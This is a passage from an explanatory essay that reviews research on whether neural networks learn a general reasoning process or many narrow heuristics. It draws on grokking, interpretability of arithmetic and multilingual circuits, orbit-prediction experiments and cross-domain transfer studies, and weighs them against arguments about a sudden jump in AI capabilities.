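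The gap between the two kinds of error shrinks steeply as tasks are added, but Bai and Huang point out that this isn't a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which applies to infinitely large systems. Yue Lu and colleagues found a true phase transition in a similar network by letting its size grow without limit. The transition was continuous, meaning that behaviour starts to change at the threshold but doesn't jump.

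The solvable network is weaker evidence about where a general method comes from, because the researchers built most of the method into its design. The network already combines the examples in the prompt, so training only has to find the right weights for combining them. The network also has nowhere to store a list of tasks. The result still confirms that training on varied tasks leads to a general solution.

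### Grokking

Networks can also learn a general rule long after they get all their training examples right. Alethea Power and colleagues found this in networks trained on arithmetic with remainders, and named it grokking. In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A network trained on some of the 12,769 possible sums soon gets those right and nearly all the others wrong. If training continues long enough, it rather suddenly starts to get the others right too.

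*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two circuits, parts of the network that each carry out an identifiable computation. One memorizes the training sums and the other computes the remainder. Both give the right answers in training, but they differ in efficiency, or how confident their answers can be for a given size of weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. The delay occurs because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

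Weight decay also supplies what the argument from simplicity lacked, a term in the loss that acts like a penalty on long rules:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

The memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional sum it stores, while the general circuit can handle new sums without larger weights. There should therefore be a critical data set size at which the two are equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which they could only memorize. The weights these networks needed for a given level of confidence grew with the number of sums, whereas the weights needed by networks that used only the general circuit stayed the same.

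The theory also predicted that a network that had learned the general rule would lose it if training continued on fewer sums than the critical number, because memorizing would again be more efficient. Nobody had seen this before, but it happened, even though the network already got all the remaining sums right. Its accuracy on other sums dropped from perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of data set sizes, and the strength of the weight decay did not affect where that range fell. Near the critical size, both circuits can contribute to the network's answers. Out of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six settled at a middling accuracy, such as 83%.

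These predictions are some of the best evidence that training favors general rules because they need smaller weights. Weight decay can't be the full explanation, though, because grokking sometimes happens without it, only more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect.

In grokking the network memorizes first and generalizes later, while in the regression experiments it could generalize first and memorize later. The formula for loss and complexity suggests why. The general rule for remainders is exactly right, so memorizing has no lasting advantage in loss, and the network ends up with the more efficient solution. In regression the bills are noisy and the prompt is short, so knowing the actual shops always helps. A general process is therefore most likely to last where the training examples are enough to determine the answer by reasoning alone,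 which is closer to being true of mathematics than of contract law.

### From one sum to many tasks

Grokking concerns the number of examples of one task. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, varied the number of tasks as well. Each task has two hidden numbers, a and b, and asks for

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29$$

There are 29² = 841 such tasks. The network sees up to 32 examples from one of them and has to work out the answers without being told a and b.

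A six-layer network trained on few tasks could solve those tasks on new inputs but couldn't solve other tasks. It had in effect learned to recognize which task it was facing. With 256 or more training tasks, it could also solve tasks it hadn't been trained on, though its accuracy on the training tasks got worse. The network trained on 256 tasks later lost this ability and went back to memorizing, while the one trained on 512 kept it.

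The network's pattern of right and wrong answers on new tasks shows how it solved them. Suppose a task has a = 5 and b = 7, and the prompt shows that the input (2, 3) gives 2. The input (4, 6) is twice (2, 3), so its answer must be 4. Given only a few examples, networks solved only inputs that were multiples of an earlier one. Given about ten, a four-layer network also combined examples. If the prompt also shows that (1, 1) gives 12, then (3, 4) is the sum of (2, 3) and (1, 1), so its answer is 2 + 12 = 14. A two-layer network barely learned to combine examples despite enough variety in its training, probably because it was too small.

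These methods pass the combination test for a reusable process, at least for this kind of arithmetic. But the training data had to be carefully prepared. He and colleagues put equal numbers of sequences from every task into each batch, gave all tasks the same inputs, and chose the training tasks in groups of four that fitted together. When they drew the batches at random, the network couldn't learn any of the tasks. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the text used to train language models isn't balanced this way.

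### Every task has the same form

In each of these experiments, the tasks all use one formula with different numbers in it, which is a more important limitation than the size of the networks. Two shops differ in their eight prices, and two remainder tasks differ in the values of a and b. The prompt supplies those numbers, so a general method needs to store almost nothing about a particular task.

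The tasks in these experiments differ only in a few numbers, so s in the break-even formula is close to zero and Premise 1 is true by construction. The experiments show that enough variety can lead a network to a single procedure when one covers every task, but they can't show that chemistry and contract law share such a procedure.

The tests of generalization are narrow in the same way. Each team tested its networks on new members of the family they had trained on, but premise 4 is about new domains. There's no reason to think that the regression network could do arithmetic with remainders, even after training on a million shops. A harder test would train one network on regression, urns, remainders and many other families, then measure how quickly it learned a family left out of its training. If the families shared only a little structure, the network might learn a bundle of fairly good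 procedures, with a general method for each family and a way to recognize which one applied.

Wurgaft and colleagues suspect that their trade-off also explains a language experiment by Tian Qin and colleagues. In that experiment, a model learned either a set of heuristics or the underlying grammar, depending on how diverse and complex its training sentences were. But grammar is only one domain, and people wrote its rules into the sentences.

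It's also hard to turn the thresholds into predictions about large models. Raventós and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to divide a language data set into tasks or measure their diversity. Hubinger and colleagues had the same trouble counting instances. With a threshold of 2,000 tasks per hidden number, current models would be far above or far below it depending on how tasks are counted.

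### Whether a general process would arrive suddenly

The DeepMind researchers who broke the sharp left turn into separate claims treated the claim that abilities will generalize in a jump as optional. The small experiments seem to support that claim with their thresholds and late bursts of accuracy, though a threshold in the number of tasks isn't a jump in time. The regression study trained a separate network for each number of tasks, so it shows that networks with different training end up different, but not that any one of them changed suddenly during training.

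Grokking does happen within a single network. Varma and colleagues say that the change is sharp because there are no intermediate circuits between memorizing and general ones. They don't expect such a sharp change in realistic settings, where good performance takes many families of circuits (for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on) that networks learn at different speeds. If intermediate solutions are common, a model can move from heuristics towards a general process through a long series of small improvements.

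Some apparent jumps in ability result from how tests are scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, examined reports that abilities appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. If a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score for completely correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden jump even though the average number of correct digits rises steadily from five to seven to nine. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

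This removes much of the evidence for jumps, but some of the worry remains. A ten-step plan with one wrong step may be worthless, in which case the harsh score is the one that matters. Smooth improvement in each step helps people notice a dangerous ability in time only if they are measuring the steps. The DeepMind researchers raised a similar possibility, that many skills could improve gradually but be held back by a single missing skill, and would all become useful at once when the model acquired it.

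Eric Michaud and colleagues explain how sudden learning of single skills can add up to smooth progress. Their quantization model, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), treats what a network knows as a large number of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. The skills differ in how often the data call for them, and networks learn the most useful ones first. If the kth skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss that remains after learning n skills is roughly

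$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 1, the first 10 skills leave about 6% of the cases uncovered, 100 leave 0.6%, and 1,000 leave 0.06%. The uncovered share falls smoothly even though each skill is learned all at once. Michaud and colleagues saw this in networks that learned hundreds of small puzzles of unequal frequency, where the total loss fell smoothly while the loss on each puzzle fell abruptly. Varma and colleagues note that their account of grokking has a similar structure, with only two algorithms.

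The quantization model resembles a bundle of heuristics, which would produce a smooth loss curve. It doesn't rule out a general process, however, because some of the skills could be useful in every domain. Such skills would be needed all the time, so the model implies that networks should learn them early, perhaps even in weak models. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found a modest example in 2022. Fairly early in training, language models abruptly form circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copy what came next, whatever the subject.

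The exception would be a skill that is useful everywhere but very hard to learn. A network might go without it for a long time, as in grokking, and once the network learned it, predictions would improve in many domains together. This kind of sudden arrival best fits Soares's forecast, and it should be visible in broad measures of ability.

So far there is little sign of a sudden jump in AI capabilities across domains. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In a September 2026 data insight, the research organization Epoch AI reported that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, reported that growth had become about 90% faster after April 2024. That is a large acceleration, but the score then rose fairly steadily, without a jump. An average can easily hide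 a jump in one domain, but a jump in all of them would be much harder to hide.

A steady trend is weaker evidence about the future, because a network's accuracy on new problems also looks steady when it is about to grok. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the insides of such networks and found that the general circuit had been growing smoothly while accuracy on new sums barely changed. They could measure this growth only because they had already worked out how the circuit does addition.

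## What has been found inside trained networks

Nanda and colleagues could watch a general circuit form during training because their network was small and did only modular addition. Large language models learn from nearly everything people write, so it's much harder to tell what methods they have acquired. Ordinary arithmetic is a good place to start, because a short general method exists and the argument from shared structure implies that training should find it.

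Researchers mostly copy internal numbers from one problem into the network's calculation for another, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network. The parts where this changes the answer form the circuit for that task, and researchers then try to work out what each part does.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models were the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In the smaller Llama, the circuit identified for arithmetic accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right.

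The circuit contains a few attention heads, components that copy information from one position in a text to another. They bring the two numbers and the minus sign together at the equals sign, where later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, are enough to do this. A neuron is an internal number that is high for some inputs and low for others, and a high value makes certain outputs more likely. One neuron in Llama is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the inputs, such as whether the first number is even.

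The network reaches the answer 158 by combining several rules, and no single neuron computes it. Suppose, to simplify, that one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours those from 140 to 165, and a third favours those that end in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three.

Nikankin and colleagues tried to match the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this kind, and 91% matched. When they disabled every neuron that followed a given rule, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Much of the ability remained because each problem falls under several rules, and the other rules still made the right answer more likely.

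This is the clearest example of a bundle of heuristics in a language model. Pythia's developers saved copies of it throughout training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check how the heuristics had formed. They accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign that a general method came first, or that one later replaced the heuristics, as Krakovna and colleagues had suggested might happen.

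The test is less favourable to the general method than it looks, though, because Llama 3 receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol rather than as the separate digits that a person would add and carry. Nikankin and colleagues say that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

### Narrow rules in unrelated texts

Five months later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced part of the model with an easier-to-read imitation made of 30 million "features", artificial neurons that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. They then traced how the features affect one another. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the last digits,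 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical observations, one measurement starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the feature helps predict that this one ends at minute 45. In a list of references, it helps predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* dates from 1995, since the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

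A rule can therefore be both narrow and reusable. This one handles a single entry in the table of one-digit sums, so it is clearly a heuristic, but it works in astronomy, accounting and bibliographies. Asking whether a network has learned a bundle of heuristics or a reusable process overlooks this possibility.

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reports another case of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model uses its machinery for addition rather than separate rules for months. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

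### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which counted against the prediction from simplicity, is especially relevant because physics is the argument's own example of structure that holds everywhere. They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets that obeyed Newton's laws but didn't pull on one another. The network received the positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. After training, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that nothing moves.

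Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits in the 17th century. He knew that planets move in ellipses, but not why. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that covers much more:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network could predict positions well with either kind of knowledge, so Vafa and colleagues tested what it could easily learn next.

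The researchers began with the state of a solar system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. In Newton's mechanics, the state determines everything that happens next. They made up 100 small tasks whose answers could be calculated from the state with a simple formula, and for each one fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 examples. If the network had organized its knowledge around the state, it should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

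Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a much larger set of solar systems, and applied symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which includes neither the distance nor the other mass.

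To check that the test could be passed, the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar cases it has seen. Symbolic regression on this method's predictions recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

Unknown masses don't seem to explain the network's failure. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around the sun, so the path doesn't reveal the planet's mass. But Vafa and colleagues supplied two true forces from every test system, which left only the distance to vary. For our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered. The network still failed, as did another trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

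The result is a problem for Yudkowsky's idea, in item 21, that "reality hits back". Newton's laws governed every training example, and every wrong prediction raised the loss, but the network didn't learn the law of gravitation in a form it could use for anything else.

It is weaker evidence against premise 3, because the ten million solar systems are all examples of one task. If a network only has to predict the positions of planets, Newton's law has little advantage over a good method for continuing ellipses. The law becomes the shorter description when the network also has to predict tides and the motion of falling apples and cannonballs. A fairer test would train a network on all of these and then have it predict the force.

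Language models have had much more varied training, and their training text contains Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path at 450 points and the strength of the force at ten of those points, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' predictions for the remaining points were mostly poor. A model that suspected gravity could have filled in the rest, because multiplying each of the ten numbers by the squared distance gives the same result every time. The test was small, with five solar systems, and used models from the first half of 2025. Companies have released much stronger models since then, and the test would be easy to repeat.

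The same study also looked at networks trained on records of Othello games. Their preferred moves were legal more than 99% of the time, but when fine-tuned on new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had apparently learned as much about the board as their training task required.

The networks' knowledge of Othello was still useful for other tasks. After fine-tuning, a network already trained on Othello could tell which colour had more pieces on the board 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So a network can reuse its knowledge within a domain even when that knowledge falls well short of the real rules or the full state.

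### Fractured representations

Gradient descent may partly cause such patchy knowledge. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network splits what should be one piece of knowledge into several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

One study compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred some of them by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked, and others were trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced practically identical pictures. But in a bred network that draws a skull, changing a single weight opens the mouth, while similar changes to the network trained to draw the same skull distort the picture in ways that make little sense.

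It's hard to say how much this applies to large models. Each network had to draw only one picture, so its training didn't reward reuse. The bred networks also had a long history of drawing other pictures, which could even support premise 3, since the networks with the more varied past were better organized. But the comparison shows that a perfect score is very weak evidence of how a network is organized.

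### Parts that several tasks share

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether GPT-2 Medium, a small model by current standards, uses the same components for two different tasks. In the first task, Matthew and Robert are at school, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model has to supply the name Matthew. In the second, the text describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

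Of the 32 attention heads that mattered in either task, 25 mattered in both. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes as those for the two tasks would share only about two. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word (Robert or pencil) and others copy one of the options into the answer. The main difference is in the step between, where the model uses the repetition to exclude Robert in the names task and to find the pencil in the colours task.

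The model got only 49.6% of the colours right. The three heads that exclude the wrong name were also active in the colours task, but they acted on the right colour as much as on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and a fourth that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so the model couldn't have done this without them. But the experiment shows that the part that excludes options works on colours as well as on names. It also shows that training can produce a reusable part without connecting it where it would help, which the argument from shared structure doesn't predict.

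The two tasks are also more alike than chemistry and law, because both involve choosing one item from a short list in the text. Merullo and colleagues mention a circuit for comparing the size of numbers, found in a smaller version of GPT-2, that has almost nothing in common with the circuit for names.

Lindsey and colleagues found more extensive sharing between languages. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model answered with a synonym in the language of the question. The replacement had to be several times stronger than normal, and English seems to be the model's default language in some respects, so the sharing is not complete.

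Sharing also seems to increase with ability. When Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. The 2025 paper *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found shared representations even in models trained without English or any other dominant language.

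Languages are a very favourable case, however, because translation changes the words but not the facts. A model that separates the two can reuse nearly everything it has learned. Chemistry and contract law differ in their facts as well, so a model can reuse less between them.

Another way to look for shared procedures is to trace a model's answers back to its training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each document in a large sample of the training text had influenced particular answers from models with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the influential documents were mostly different for each question, and they often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type. These documents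 usually didn't contain the answer, but often showed how to work it out, with a formula or a piece of code.

This is good evidence that models learn procedures as well as facts. But the overlap was between problems of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line, which suggests a collection of procedures. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that training on the output of particular simple algorithms improved particular abilities.

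### A shared workspace

Something in the network has to connect small steps such as copying a name and adding two digits. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic may have found part of it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The paper's main idea comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialized processes run separately, and a few of their results at a time go into a shared workspace that all of them can read.

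To look for such a workspace, the researchers found, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal numbers that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point. They averaged over a thousand texts so that the pattern wouldn't depend on any one context, then checked where these patterns appeared while the model did other tasks. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, confirmed the most important results on two related models, and used the newer Claude Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

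In one example, researchers told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2. Partway through the copying, the pattern for "nine" appeared in the middle layers and the pattern for "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence.

Further experiments tested whether these patterns have any effect. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport, and the pattern for soccer appeared. When they replaced it with the pattern for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. They also separated the part of the model's concept representations made up of these patterns, typically only 6–7% of the variation, from the rest. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest with equal force.

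The researchers report that a model can still write fluently when they suppress the workspace, but it does worse at more complex reasoning. They also found that the model's weights read from and write to the workspace's patterns more widely than other patterns. Usually no more than about 25 are active at once.

This is probably the best evidence so far that a language model has a component that many kinds of reasoning share. But different kinds of reasoning can share a workspace without sharing a procedure, just as lawyers and accountants in one office can leave their results on the same whiteboard without using each other's methods. A bundle of heuristics could also use a workspace, and would benefit a great deal, because each rule could build on the results of rules it isn't directly connected to.

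Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the method is imperfect. For instance, it mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own models, although a blog post, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Comparisons between domains

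The most direct way to test premise 3 on a language model is to compare the circuits it uses in different domains. Several studies from 2026 did this, and most found less sharing than the premise suggests.

The largest study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), covers 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the neurons that affect the answer, then measured how much the sets of neurons overlap. They conclude that models develop a modular organization, in which tasks in different areas rely on different neurons, somewhat like the separate networks in the human brain.

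*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from five models. The circuits for analysing clauses within clauses had little in common with those for analysing brackets within brackets in calculations, even though a single procedure for nested structures would work on both. The paper calls this conclusion tentative, partly because the language tasks were rather mixed and all in English.

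*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) comes closest to comparing chemistry with contract law. It recorded the internal numbers of models with 8 and 70 billion weights as they reasoned about law, science, code and mathematics, and found that the domains occupy distinct regions. Legal reasoning also changed much more than scientific reasoning between the small model and the large one. But the recordings come from the final layer, which mainly encodes the next word, and lawyers and scientists use different words. The regions could therefore look distinct even if the same procedure produced all the reasoning.

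Models share more components between the steps of a single kind of reasoning. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that apply rules to facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three attention heads each read the rule, the rule's condition and the fact. But Llama mostly shares heads for reading information, while the Qwen models share them for making decisions. If training pulled every model toward the same core, the models would probably share heads for more similar purposes.

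Shared circuits also seem to affect how well models generalize. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models do better across sums written in numerals and sums written in words when the circuits for the two formats overlap. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), parts of the model identified on symbolic problems partly carried over to the same kind of problem in plain English. Both versions have yes-or-no answers, however, so the shared parts may handle only the answer and not the reasoning. The paper warns against assuming either that circuits carry over to a new setting or that they don't.

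### What the methods can miss

Failing to find a general process is weaker evidence against one than it would be with better tools. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The method also can't show why attention heads attend to one part of a text and not another. In the example with opposites, a crucial step from "opposite" to "large" runs through attention, so they couldn't trace it. A general process might consist largely of directing information to the right place, and the method can't show how that happens.

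The search may also be biased towards heuristics, because a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is much easier to recognize than a procedure spread over thousands of neurons. Nikankin and colleagues admit that they defined the types of rule in advance, from patterns that made sense to people.

Measures of overlap between tasks can be too high or too low. They depend on how many parts of the network the researcher counts as important, and two tasks can share parts just because both involve reading English or answering yes or no.

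Finally, most of these experiments use short prompts and examine how the model produces a single word. Models that write out their reasoning can combine thousands of such steps. A model might use a collection of heuristics for each step and still follow a general method across its written reasoning, much as a person can do long division without knowing how they remember that 7 × 8 is 56. None of these studies examines the strongest models of autumn 2026, which write out much of their reasoning.

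### Shared parts and local rules

With those reservations, the findings fit a mixture better than either pure alternative. Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of mechanism when they asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One path went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced Texas with California in that path, the model's output became Sacramento. A second path connected Dallas directly to Austin.

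The compression argument predicts something like this mixture, as long as it isn't taken to require a single process. The design could have several levels, with a small core, pieces that related domains share, and individual facts. The workspace could then belong to the core, the heads that copy names and colours could be among the shared pieces, and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin could belong with the facts.

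The parts researchers have found in the core and the shared pieces are still much simpler than the process Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which would search for good actions in any domain. The closest thing to it in these studies is planning in poetry. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku starts the second line of a couplet, features for possible rhymes are often active, and they influence the whole line. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted a different rhyme into 25 poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. This is a form of look-ahead outside board games, but they found it in only about half of the poems they examined and didn't test whether the same parts plan anything else.

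It is also unclear how a model selects the right parts. Before the addition features can help with a citation, the model has to detect that the citation calls for addition and identify which numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does this. It may have a long list of cues, such as a journal title followed by a volume number, which would just be more heuristics. Or it may have a general way of identifying what a problem requires, like the router that can split up a patent dispute, which would be a reusable reasoning process.

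## Does training in some domains raise ability in others?

If a model has a general way of identifying what a problem requires, training it on one kind of problem should make it better at others, as Premise 4 predicts. The basic test, which doesn't require looking inside the model, is to train a finished model further in one domain and compare its scores in another domain before and after.

If a model's maths score rises after it practises games, the result can be hard to interpret. The model may reason better, but it may also have learned to put its final answer where the grading program looks for it, or the training may have brought out something it could already do, as almost any extra training might. An experiment on transfer is weak evidence of better reasoning unless it controls for the last two explanations.

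### From games to mathematics

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two simple games. The model has about 7 billion weights and accepts pictures as well as text. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model must name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it gets two pictures of an object and must decide whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

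The training included no maths problems, but the model's average on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. Its average on two geometry tests rose from 44.8% to 57.1%, and its score on arithmetic questions about pictures of simple objects rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Its score on university-level questions in six disciplines, from art to engineering, rose by only two points.

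Xie and colleagues ran good controls. When they rewarded random moves in Snake instead of good ones, the model averaged 49.4% across the maths, geometry and arithmetic tests, almost the same as its 49.1% before training. With the correct rewards it averaged 62.3%, so it must have learned something from the game itself. Training it to imitate the correct moves, instead of rewarding it for finding them, lowered its maths score by nearly ten points.

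The game prompts contained a little mathematics in hints written by another language model, such as a suggestion to work out the distance to each apple along the grid. But most of the gain remained without these hints, with an average of 59.5%.

The model seems to have learned fairly specific skills. Training on Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while training on Rotation helped most with questions about angles and lengths. This looks more like the transfer of particular skills that each game shares with certain maths problems than an improvement in one general process.

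In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models trained by playing text-based games against copies of themselves. The games were noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Training on all three raised the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other academic subjects. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model instead raised it to 39.7%.

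Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning to find out what had transferred. Late in training, 72% of the game records and 71% of the maths solutions included case-by-case reasoning. Calculations of expected value, the average result weighted by probability, appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the maths solutions. This makes sense, because checking cases is useful almost anywhere, while expected values matter only when something depends on chance. Such habits resemble Soares's "instrumental lessons".

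The gain was much smaller in models that had already received more training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already wrote out long reasoning, improved from 60.4% to 61.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 23.9% to 25.9%. If games taught a form of reasoning that other training doesn't, these models should have gained more.

Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice against one of Google's models, but 97.6% after practising only noughts and crosses. Noughts and crosses has no dice, so it can hardly have taught the model about probability. A version that its developers had trained to follow instructions also won 97.6%, without any practice at games. The base model probably failed for some simple reason, such as not stating its moves properly, which either kind of training would fix.

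### When domains interfere

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of training a model on mathematics, computer programming and logic puzzles, alone and in combination. The model was the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not been trained to follow instructions. The table gives its average percentage score in each domain. The programming score after training on all three domains was calculated from the study's overall average.

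| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Programming | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and programming | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Programming and puzzles | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 |

Training on either mathematics or puzzles raises ability in the other, as the argument from shared structure predicts. Training on mathematics, puzzles and programming together also gave the best average over all the tests, 56.6%. But training on just mathematics and puzzles lowered the programming score by 22.6 points, although mathematics alone lowered it by only 3.2 and puzzles alone raised it. The puzzle score was highest after training on puzzles alone, and every added domain reduced it.

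Adding a domain leaves the others with a smaller share of the training, so some competition between them is expected. The large drop in programming ability after training on mathematics and puzzles is harder to explain if all three rely on a shared process. At the least, these domains depend on parts of the model that training for another domain can damage.

However, part of the interference may come from the form of the answers. Li and colleagues trained another version of the model on puzzles and then tested it on mathematics. It solved 73.2% of the problems when the prompt was worded as in training, but only 1.8% with a different standard wording. Only the instructions around the questions had changed, so the model had not lost its mathematical ability.

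Gains can also look larger than they are when a model is partly learning the expected form of answer. On one test of logic puzzles, a model scored 0.3% before extra training and 31.2% after training on programming alone. But the instruction-following version of the same model scored 31.5% with no extra training. When Li and colleagues trained that version on the programming exercises, its score on this test rose by less than one point, though it rose by three points on one maths test and seven on another kind of puzzle. These smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much reasoning carries over.

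*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with four domains. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time and measured its percentage-point gain in each of the four.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
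| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

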